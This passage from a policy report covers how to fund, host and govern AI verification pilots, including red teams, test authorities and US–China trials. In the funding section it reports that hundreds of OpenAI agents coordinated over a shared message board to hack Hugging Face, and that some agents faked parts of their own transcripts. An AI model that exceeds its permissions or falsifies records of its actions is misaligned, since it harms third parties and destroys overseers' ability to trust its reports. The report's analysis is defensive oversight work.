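Milton suggests joint grants from UK AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA could then pay the builder, leaving UK AISI free to act as test authority, though foreign governments would still see both as part of the British state. CAISI could contribute less money, since its entire annual budget of $10 million would not cover the rack-scale pilot.

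Grants from a safety institute would also let it use experts it could not hire at government salaries. Their main weakness is that many people in a small field would soon depend on the same institute for funding. A red team that hopes for a second grant may hesitate to embarrass a builder that the institute has publicly supported. Awarding the red team's contract through a separate body, such as the AI Verification Consortium proposed by the Institute for Progress, would reduce this problem.

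### What happens when the tested company pays in kind

AI companies own the newest hardware, and the Institute for Progress hopes they will contribute it to shared testbeds. It estimates that an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, more than anyone is known to have spent on AI verification. But a company that lends servers can take them back, and one that provides computing credits decides how much work the recipient can do.

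In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents. It took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, that July. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they were using a shared message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI.

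The credits paid for AI agents that read some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR believes it could not have done the investigation in the time available without them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that they gave misleading accounts of what they read. OpenAI also raised the limit on processing speed from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The increase helped greatly, but it also shows how much the work depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

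*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the $400,000 and noted that OpenAI had supplied the credits for an inquiry into its own agents. It also reported that California's legislature had passed SB 813, a bill requiring the state to certify independent organizations to test AI models by January 2028. Those organizations could face the same question about who pays for their computing.

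METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations that their frontier AI employees make or direct. It has a conflict of interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Its funders include foundations, individual donors and UK AISI. It does use a substantial number of free tokens from the companies it studies, for general research as well as evaluations. Tokens can't pay salaries, so it is reasonable to treat them differently from money, but a company could still slow METR's research by withdrawing them.

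In this case the credits were probably a smaller problem than OpenAI's control over access. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and added one of the seven questions that the two sides agreed on. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its drafting and redactions. Replacing the credits with a cash grant from a foundation would not have removed that fear.

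METR reported that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, which reflected poorly on OpenAI. This is some evidence that METR wasn't biased in OpenAI's favor, though it can't show what a fully independent inquiry would have found. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also names the security company CrowdStrike among the external advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. In both cases, OpenAI chose which outside group to give access to.

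The funder could avoid the problem with credits by buying the computing itself, preferably from a company with no connection to the prover. The $400,000 cost is only about 7% of the two-server budget. A model from another developer would also be less likely to share the blind spots of the system under test.

Some evaluators think refusing payment is the wrong way to protect their independence. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. If only unpaid evaluators count as independent, only those with generous donors can take part, and companies can get expensive tests for free. The difficulty is collecting money from the companies without letting each one choose and pay its own evaluator.

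### A shared fund with neutral assignment

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system of accredited auditors, financed by fees from companies that opt in. A federal clearinghouse would oversee the auditors and assign them to audits, so that no company could reward a lenient auditor with repeat business. The proposal concerns audits of AI models, but the arrangement could work for AI verification too. Companies would pay into a common fund, and its managers would choose the red team for each pilot.

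Pooling limits the damage that any one contributor can do by leaving. If *n* companies pay equal shares and the budget includes a contingency of *c*, the contingency covers the loss of one company as long as

*n* ≥ (1 + *c*) / *c*.

With a contingency of 20%, the fund needs at least six companies to absorb the loss of one. Each of the six would pay just under $1 million for the two-server pilot. With only three companies, one departure would remove a third of the money and could end the project. Collecting all the money before the pilot starts would be safer still.

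Pooling funds does not help if all the contributors want the same result. Even AI companies that compete fiercely might all prefer a mild report on a method that governments could use to regulate them. Opt-in fees increase this risk, because companies could leave together after a harsh result. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is a reason to doubt a federal clearinghouse too. China would also have no reason to trust an American agency to assign the red team for a joint trial.

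Foundations can pool money too. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025), a consortium that includes Longview offers grants of $50,000 to $750,000 over two years for projects that reduce nuclear dangers. A two-server pilot would need about eight of the largest grants, so a fund for AI verification would have to make fewer and larger awards. One member of the nuclear consortium is anonymous. A pilot should not accept anonymous funders, because outsiders could not check whether they owned shares in the prover or the builder.

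### Prizes

A prize works well when the goal is easy to define and nobody knows which team will reach it. The Institute for Progress cites ZPrize, an industry-funded competition that paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average improvements ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and gains reached 150 times in one category. All the entries are open source. Similar prizes could reward faster proofs of AI workloads or better ways to recognize training from power and temperature readings. Early evidence suggests that recognizing training may be trivial if nobody disguises it, so the prize should go to methods that work against deliberate disguise.

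Under US law, federal agencies can already hold competitions with private prize money and let a nonprofit run them, but they may not give a donor special consideration in return. AI companies could therefore contribute to a prize without gaining a legal claim to favorable treatment. They could still informally influence which problem is chosen, so the test authority should write the rules before seeking donations.

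Prizes are much less reliable for attacks. Suppose a flaw exists and each of *k* teams has an independent chance *p* of finding it. The chance that nobody claims the prize is

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

If five teams each have a 20% chance of finding a flaw, all five will miss it about a third of the time. A prize may also go unclaimed because good attackers had better-paid work. Or someone may have found a flaw and kept it secret, because an intelligence agency or criminal group would value it more than the prize money.

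Longview Philanthropy considered three ways to fund attackers: dedicated teams, closed competitions for vetted teams with time and resources, and competitions open to anyone. A dedicated team best suits a pilot that includes attacks, because the funder knows how much effort went into them. The team could receive a fixed fee, plus a bonus for each flaw the test authority confirms. A later open competition might attract people with unusual ideas, but it should not replace the paid work.

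### Rival states that each pay their own side

In a joint trial, each government could pay for its own servers, engineers and attackers. Neither could cut off the other team's funding, and each would have a stake in finishing. The Soviet Academy and NRDC roughly followed this pattern with their seismic stations in 1986.

Some costs are shared even with separate budgets. In the rack-scale pilot, two test authority employees cost $0.9 million and the site costs $0.8 million. The contingency brings the total to about $2 million, so each government could deposit $1 million with the host before equipment moves. If one side later withdrew, its deposit would pay for storing the records and publishing a report on what happened.

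The drawback of joint funding is that either government can stop the pilot, and both may take a long time to approve their share. One side might also send a weak team to learn from the other's attacks while revealing few of its own methods. Requiring each side to provide a minimum number of red team days would help, though neither can verify how hard the other's experts are trying. Foundations could pay for a smaller trial between universities in the meantime.

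### Terms that protect the pilot

The funder should commit all the money before the builder installs anything. An independent trustee could hold it and release part of it after each stage, whether or not the system passes. If the funder cannot commit the full amount, it should at least reserve enough for the attack and the report. In the two-server pilot, the red team and one test authority employee cost $1.45 million, or about 30% of the budget before contingency. With that sum in reserve, a funder who disliked the early results could not prevent the attack. The contract should allow early termination only for specific reasons, such as fraud or danger to staff.

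The prover should never pay the red team, whether in cash, credits, hardware or promises of later work. The test authority should hire the red team and approve its invoices. The prover may contribute to a common fund if it has no say in how the fund's managers spend the money. The same rule should apply to the builder, because it may lose future customers if the red team defeats its system.

The test authority's right to publish needs more protection than METR had at OpenAI, where the company could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR did secure one useful right, which was to include a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions. A pilot's contract should give the test authority the same right and limit deletions to an agreed list that excludes the pass-or-fail result.

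The report should name every funder and state what each contributed, valuing donated hardware and credits at market price. It should also disclose funders' investments in the prover or builder, and any jobs there that red team members recently held or have been promised. Disclosure cannot remove a conflict of interest, and METR's disclosure gave critics their main point. But readers would have had much better reason to distrust the findings if they had learned about the $400,000 from a leak.

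## Dividing the roles and choosing the institutions for a given pilot

Contract terms can protect a pilot's funding and its report only if separate institutions hold the conflicting roles. Someone also has to bring those institutions together, sign the agreements and keep the pilot on schedule. A single institute or a consortium of companies and government could do this, or two countries could each run their own trial and compare the results.

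### One lead institute

Having one institute lead the pilot is the quickest arrangement. UK AISI, for instance, could rent servers and hire a red team without waiting for a partner's legal approval. This works best when the results are meant for the institute's own government. However, the lead institute may gradually take over more jobs, because doing something in-house is easier than finding another organization to do it. The institute should decide at the outset whether it is managing the pilot or judging it.

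The United States has no obvious lead agency. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* divides the government's work on advanced AI into technical evaluation, national security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorization, and finds that no agency combines all five, which creates what it calls an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows most about testing models but cannot control their release, while the security agencies have more authority but less experience with models. China has a similar gap. Several ministries and regulators share responsibility for AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

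An institute that can run a pilot may be unable to commit its government to anything. The pilot agreement should name a second body that can, and an official from that body should attend from the first meeting. Otherwise the engineers may finish a successful trial and then have to explain it from the beginning to treaty negotiators.

### The AI Verification Consortium

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress proposed a larger arrangement, an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by CAISI and the AI industry and funded by philanthropists, companies and government. The institute argues that no organization is currently responsible for making sure verification technology is ready if governments suddenly need it. The consortium would decide which claims are most important to verify and by when, give grants to technical teams, and advise US diplomats on what could realistically be checked under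 an agreement.

Philanthropists could set up the pilot without the government. The Institute for Progress still wants officials involved, because they could get competing AI companies to cooperate, say which claims an international agreement would need to check, and give outsiders more confidence that the technology is viable.

The consortium would coordinate shared testbeds, with hardware from AI companies and large cloud providers. Engineers from industry, government and nonprofits would have direct access, and could tamper with verification components or break them. Some testbeds could later serve as clusters in an adversarial contest, which would run roughly like this:

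1. AI companies and governments describe the agreements they might want one day.
2. Teams from companies or national AI institutes submit verification systems. Judges look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best.
3. Each chosen team gets full control of a cluster that draws less than 1 megawatt, and runs real training, reinforcement learning or inference on it.
4. The teams sign mock agreements and try to cheat or catch each other, as outlined earlier.

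At 130 kilowatts per rack, the 1-megawatt power limit allows seven Nvidia GB200 racks, or about 500 chips, not counting power for cooling. Seven racks at $3 million each cost $21 million, so four teams equipped this way would need $84 million of hardware, about as much as the secure data center in the earlier budgets. One rack per team would cost $12 million in total and still allow most of the same attacks.

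The last part of the plan is a complete data center that can prove what it runs. Testbeds and contests can reveal weak components, but not whether the components work together at a reasonable cost. The Institute for Progress expects this to take several pilots.

The consortium would be good at getting hardware and engineers into the same place, but its structure creates some conflicts of interest. CAISI would lead the prize competitions and could help judge them, but it is also listed as a possible contestant. The companies that help lead the consortium would be the provers in many pilots. Having a nonprofit with no team in the contest do the judging would resolve both conflicts. The Institute for Progress mentions a nonprofit partner as one possible judge.

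American leadership is harder to work around. The same recommendations include having US intelligence agencies collect information on Chinese regulators, AI executives and laboratories' computer systems, and seven measures to extend the US lead in AI. These may be sensible policies for Washington, but a Chinese official who read them would hardly accept the consortium as host or test authority. The consortium could still supply open designs and experienced attackers for a joint trial.

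As of August the consortium was only a recommendation, and in November CAISI still had no permanent director. A funder should ask CAISI whether it has started work on the consortium before making plans that depend on it.

### Separate trials whose results both countries share

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves safety for its own reasons while the two exchange testing methods and learn what each other is doing. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. The paper does not propose verification pilots, but the approach suits them well.

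Suppose an American and a Chinese institute both want to test the claim that two servers ran only inference. They agree on a definition of inference, an openly available model and a list of attacks. Each runs the trial at home on its own chips, with its own red team. They exchange hashes of their complete results before they exchange reports, so that neither can change its own report undetected after reading the other's.

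A hash cannot stop an institute from leaving an embarrassing attack out of its report. The agreed list partly solves this if any listed attack without a reported result counts as a failure of the system.

The two sides also have to decide how much to share about attacks that work. Sheehan would favor sharing a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary. Attack reports need the same kind of judgement, because the other side can use them both to repair its monitors and to cheat. The institutes could share the results and repairs immediately, but withhold the exact instructions for an attack until both have fixed the flaw.

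This arrangement needs no visas or shared building and raises fewer export problems, but the evidence is weaker without visits. Sheehan expects exchanges to build confidence in how well the other side understands the risks, but not in its intentions. A pair of home trials could show that both countries have competent engineers and a system that works on both kinds of chip, but not how either host would treat foreign inspectors, which is where the 2010 exercise at Aldermaston ran into trouble.

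### Why the best attackers should come second

Whichever arrangement a funder chooses, the order of the work matters. Baker and colleagues at RAND recommend initial development and pilots first, then world-class red teaming, and only then manufacturing and adoption. The red teaming could be an international competition run by NIST or an attack by intelligence agencies. They recommend this order because the organizations needed for the later stages have little time to spare.

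The order in which institutions test a system can affect how many flaws they find. Suppose a system has 20 flaws. A commercial red team could find 12 of them, and a national cyber agency has ten weeks and finds one flaw a week. If the agency goes first, it may spend all ten weeks on flaws that the cheaper team would have found anyway. If it starts after the builder has repaired those 12, it has enough time to find the other eight.

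Following this order too strictly could also waste time. A skilled attacker who spends a day with the first drawings might spot a mistake that would take months to correct later. New mechanisms inside a chip take years to reach data centers, so builders should talk to manufacturers well before the red team has finished. It seems best to ask attackers and manufacturers for advice early, but to leave the full attack and the orders for thousands of devices until their planned stages.

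The attack must be long enough to justify moving on to adoption. If *n* independent attacks of similar quality all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After ten failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 30 it could be about 10%. These figures assume that the attacks are independent, but members of a team share ideas, so the true uncertainty is larger. A report that no attack succeeded means little unless it also gives the number of serious attempts.

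### Excluding hosts and scoring the rest

A funder can choose a host in five steps:

1. Write down the exact claim and name the people who have to believe the result.
2. List what this pilot cannot do without, such as permission to open the servers or entry for Chinese engineers.
3. Exclude every host that fails an item on the list and cannot fix it in time.
4. Score the others from 1 to 5 on technical depth, independence, freedom from classification constraints and international acceptability. A 1 means that the host barely avoided exclusion, and a 5 means no foreseeable problem.
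5. Add up the scores, then repeat the sum with independence counting double.

If the four scores are *t*, *i*, *c* and *a*, the total is

*t* + *w* × *i* + *c* + *a*,

where *w* is 1 in the first sum and 2 in the second. A host that is *D* points behind but scores *d* points more on independence takes the lead when

*w* > 1 + *D*/*d*.

The totals are only meant to reveal disagreements. Two people should score each host separately and compare their evidence wherever their scores differ by more than a point. They should also watch for double counting, since a ban on foreign visitors lowers both the classification score and the acceptability score.

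The scores below only illustrate the procedure. A funder should replace them with its own after visiting the sites.

### Case one: two servers and an inference-only claim

This pilot tests the claim that two eight-chip servers ran only inference during one month. The servers run an openly available model for real users. The pilot's audience is engineers and regulators in Europe. The red team must be able to open the servers, and the pilot must not let either the prover or the builder block the report.

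The chip vendor drops out because it would be testing its own product, and so does the builder's own workshop. UK AISI has no site of its own for the servers, so it cannot host, although it could be the test authority. Four candidates remain:

| Host | Technical depth | Independence | Freedom from classification | International acceptability | Total | Independence doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
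| Neocloud | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 18 |
| Public research institute | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 19 |
| University | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 18 |
| Weapons laboratory, unclassified building | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 13 |

The neocloud scores higher in the first sum, but the research institute overtakes it once *w* passes 1.5. Equal weights are fair if an outside body scores the attacks, because the neocloud's business ties then matter less. But if the host also acts as test authority, as the institute in Lucid's testbed does, independence should count double.

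The research institute is the safer choice in either case. A host with no say over the scoring can still make a red team's work difficult, for instance by delaying its access to the equipment for several days. The neocloud has more reason to be unhelpful when the attack is succeeding, because it depends on Nvidia for its next chips. The weapons laboratory comes last because this pilot has no secrets that would justify its restrictions.

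### Case two: a cluster under attack from a state agency

The next pilot runs on at least one full rack. A national cyber agency attacks the system, and the British government and its allies have to decide whether they would rely on it. The host must own or rent current hardware, protect the red team's findings from foreign spies, and let the test authority publish the overall result on a fixed date.

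Most campuses are not secure enough to host the pilot. A neutral state is also unsuitable, because a British or American agency is unlikely to use its best methods on foreign premises. A weapons laboratory should not host if it has a partnership with the prover, so Los Alamos could not host a test of a claim by OpenAI.

| Host | Technical depth | Independence | Freedom from classification | International acceptability | Total | Independence doubled |
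|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National supercomputing center with a guarded site | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 19 |
| Cloud company that also builds AI models | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 14 |
| Weapons laboratory, unclassified building | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 15 |

Doubling the weight on independence moves the weapons laboratory ahead of the cloud company, but the supercomputing center ranks first with either weighting. A funder can therefore stop arguing about weights and check whether the center has a spare rack.

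The instructions to the red team matter more here than in the smaller pilot. Commercial security testers usually assume they can trust at least some of the companies involved. Baker and colleagues point out that in a dispute between states, the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user might all collude against the verifier. Several computer security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally consider. The test plan should let the attackers play all of these parts and give them passwords from the operator, false paperwork from a supplier and advance notice of inspections. A test that only allows attacks from outside would leave out the most likely cheater, the organization that runs the servers.

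### Where the US–China dialogue stood in late 2026

A joint trial with China depends on politics much more than the other two pilots do. The last official dialogue on AI under President Biden took place in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue did not outlast the change of administration, mainly because, according to Asia Society, it relied on generalist diplomats and White House officials instead of bodies with technical expertise.

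In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held the first round in September as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House promised another exchange "by November", and the Chinese government said it would be "in November".

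US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). 玉渊谭天, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, expected the governments to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents they should report and how to involve more countries (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Neither list includes AI verification, although a shared definition of a serious violation would be a useful start. A week after Bessent's speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

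Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would be very hard to verify with the methods in any current pilot, because a network tap cannot show whether an officer really considered a machine's advice. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

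On 24 November, Abiri (2026) urged the US and Chinese governments in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption beside the article still described the next round of talks as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have reported that the round had taken place, though they may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

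The dialogue is therefore real but still far from sponsoring a trial. Asia Society expects a layered set of technical and political channels to take at least one to two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes steps that could come sooner, including a joint technical working group that meets regularly and safe venues, online or in third countries, where experts can disagree openly. Such a working group could oversee a pair of home trials.

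Xiao also notes that Beijing has not published a clear agenda of its own and warns both governments against new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The leaders still met, but a university planning a visit by Chinese engineers that week would have had reason to worry.

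### Case three: a joint US–China trial

Each side in this trial must be able to send engineers, bring its own devices and take the other side's devices apart. American weapons laboratories do not qualify because US law generally bars Chinese citizens from their non-public areas. Nvidia and Huawei do not qualify because each would be unacceptable to one of the governments. British and Australian sites are probably also unsuitable because of their governments' intelligence ties to the United States, unless the Chinese government accepts them in writing.

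| Host | Technical depth | Independence | Freedom from classification | International acceptability | Total | Independence doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university in each country | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 18 |
| Swiss supercomputing site | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 18 |
| Singaporean data center | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 16 |

The pair of universities leads by a point with equal weights, but Switzerland draws level when independence counts double, so the scores don't settle which host to choose. The universities would give better evidence about both kinds of chip, while Switzerland would give better evidence about a shared facility that neither side controls. Given the state of the dialogue, the universities should go first, because they can begin with home trials and add visits when the governments allow them.

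Independence also deserves less weight here than in the other cases. Nobody expects an American or Chinese university to be neutral about its own country. As in 1988, the trial gets its credibility from equal access for both sides.

Baker and colleagues discuss whether rivals should verify each other or leave it to a third party. A prover may trust a third party more not to steal secrets or damage equipment, but one takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major state. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to interview the prover's staff. A joint trial could similarly employ Swiss or Singaporean staff to keep the access log and settle small disputes, while American and Chinese engineers do the technical work.

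Sheehan warns against letting Chinese negotiators trade safety measures for looser chip controls. The same trade could come up in a pilot, since the Chinese team will need servers. Each country should supply its own servers so that nobody can present the pilot as a way around export law.

### Who would do what in each pilot

| Role | Two servers | Cluster under attack | Joint trial |
|---|---|---|---|
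| Host | Public research institute | National supercomputing center | A university in each country |
| Operator | The host | The host | The hosts |
| Builder | A verification company | A verification company, with documents from the chip vendor | Each side, from shared drawings |
| Red team | A chip security firm | A national cyber agency and an unconnected second team | Each side attacks the other's site |
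| Test authority | UK AISI, if it has not funded the builder | UK AISI, on the same condition | A panel with equal numbers from both sides and a Swiss chair |
| Funder | A foundation, through a trustee | A research agency and several foundations | Foundations at first, then each government for its own side |
| Observers | European regulators | Allied AI safety institutes | Both foreign ministries |

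Other combinations would work, but a funder who changes one entry should check the rest of the column, since a good choice for one role may rule out another institution for a different role. For example, if the foundation in the first pilot also finances the security firm's other work, it should find a different red team.

A panel with equal numbers can deadlock, and a Swiss chair with a casting vote would in effect decide every serious dispute. It may be better to let the chair decide only procedural questions, and to publish both views if the panel cannot agree on a result.

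### Clauses to settle before the equipment arrives

The institutions should sign one founding agreement before anyone installs a device, because each will be less flexible once it has money or prestige at stake. The numbers here are starting points for negotiation.

- The test authority clause names the body that decides what counts as a pass, and a deputy from another institution who takes over if the post stays empty for 30 days. CAISI's recent turnover shows why a deputy is worth having. Any change to the test plan after the start needs the test authority's written consent and appears in the final report.
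- The access list names everyone who may enter, with reserves. Suppose the trial needs six foreign engineers and each has a 90% chance of getting a visa. If only six apply, the chance that all of them succeed is 53%. If eight apply, the chance that at least six succeed is 96%. Governments often refuse whole groups at once, so the real odds will be worse, but reserves cost little.
- The security review clause sets the limits already described: 60 days at most, an agreed list of deletions and no power over the overall result. It should add that silence after the deadline counts as approval.
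- The custody clause says who holds each device at every stage, who may break a seal, and whether the device goes home, stays for inspection or ends up in a shredder. For especially important calculations, the verifier can use devices from two suppliers. Baker and colleagues suggest this as a way to expose a backdoor, since two suppliers who have not coordinated are unlikely to have built in the same one.
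- The publication clause fixes a date and separates what everyone may read from what only the parties may see. Baker and colleagues suggest that the best balance may be to open some details to public scrutiny and keep others confidential, so that a cheater cannot prepare for every check. The parties should write this division down before the attack.
- Any party may leave, but its exit triggers a public report on what happened up to that day. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. A pilot should do the same, by treating a refused inspection like a disconnected device: the claim fails for that period unless both sides agree on what happened.

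### Early signs of a badly placed pilot

Problems with a host tend to appear as delays in arranging visits before they appear in the data. The test authority should record how many days pass between each request for access and the visit. If the wait grows from two days to ten while the red team is making progress, someone should ask why. The same record will show whether one country's engineers wait longer than the other's.

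A red team that finds no flaws is another warning sign. The system may be strong, or the host may have kept the team away from the parts most worth attacking. The test authority can check by planting a few known flaws before the attack, without telling the builder or the red team. If the red team misses most of them, its failure to find anything else is poor evidence that the system works.

Roles can also change without anyone deciding that they should. The builder's engineers may start to run the servers because they are always on site, or the funder may see results before the test authority does. The operator may move its paying customers to another cluster to avoid complaints, leaving only artificial workloads in the trial. Observers whose opinion matters may stop coming, or send junior staff who cannot speak for their ministry.

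Many of these problems can be fixed at the current site. The funder can replace an observer, restore the customers or send the builder's engineers home within a week. It should move the pilot when the host controls the problem and has missed an agreed deadline for fixing it, or when a new law excludes a party that must be present. Moving is expensive, so the budget for any joint trial should include the cost of shipping and reinstalling the equipment once.
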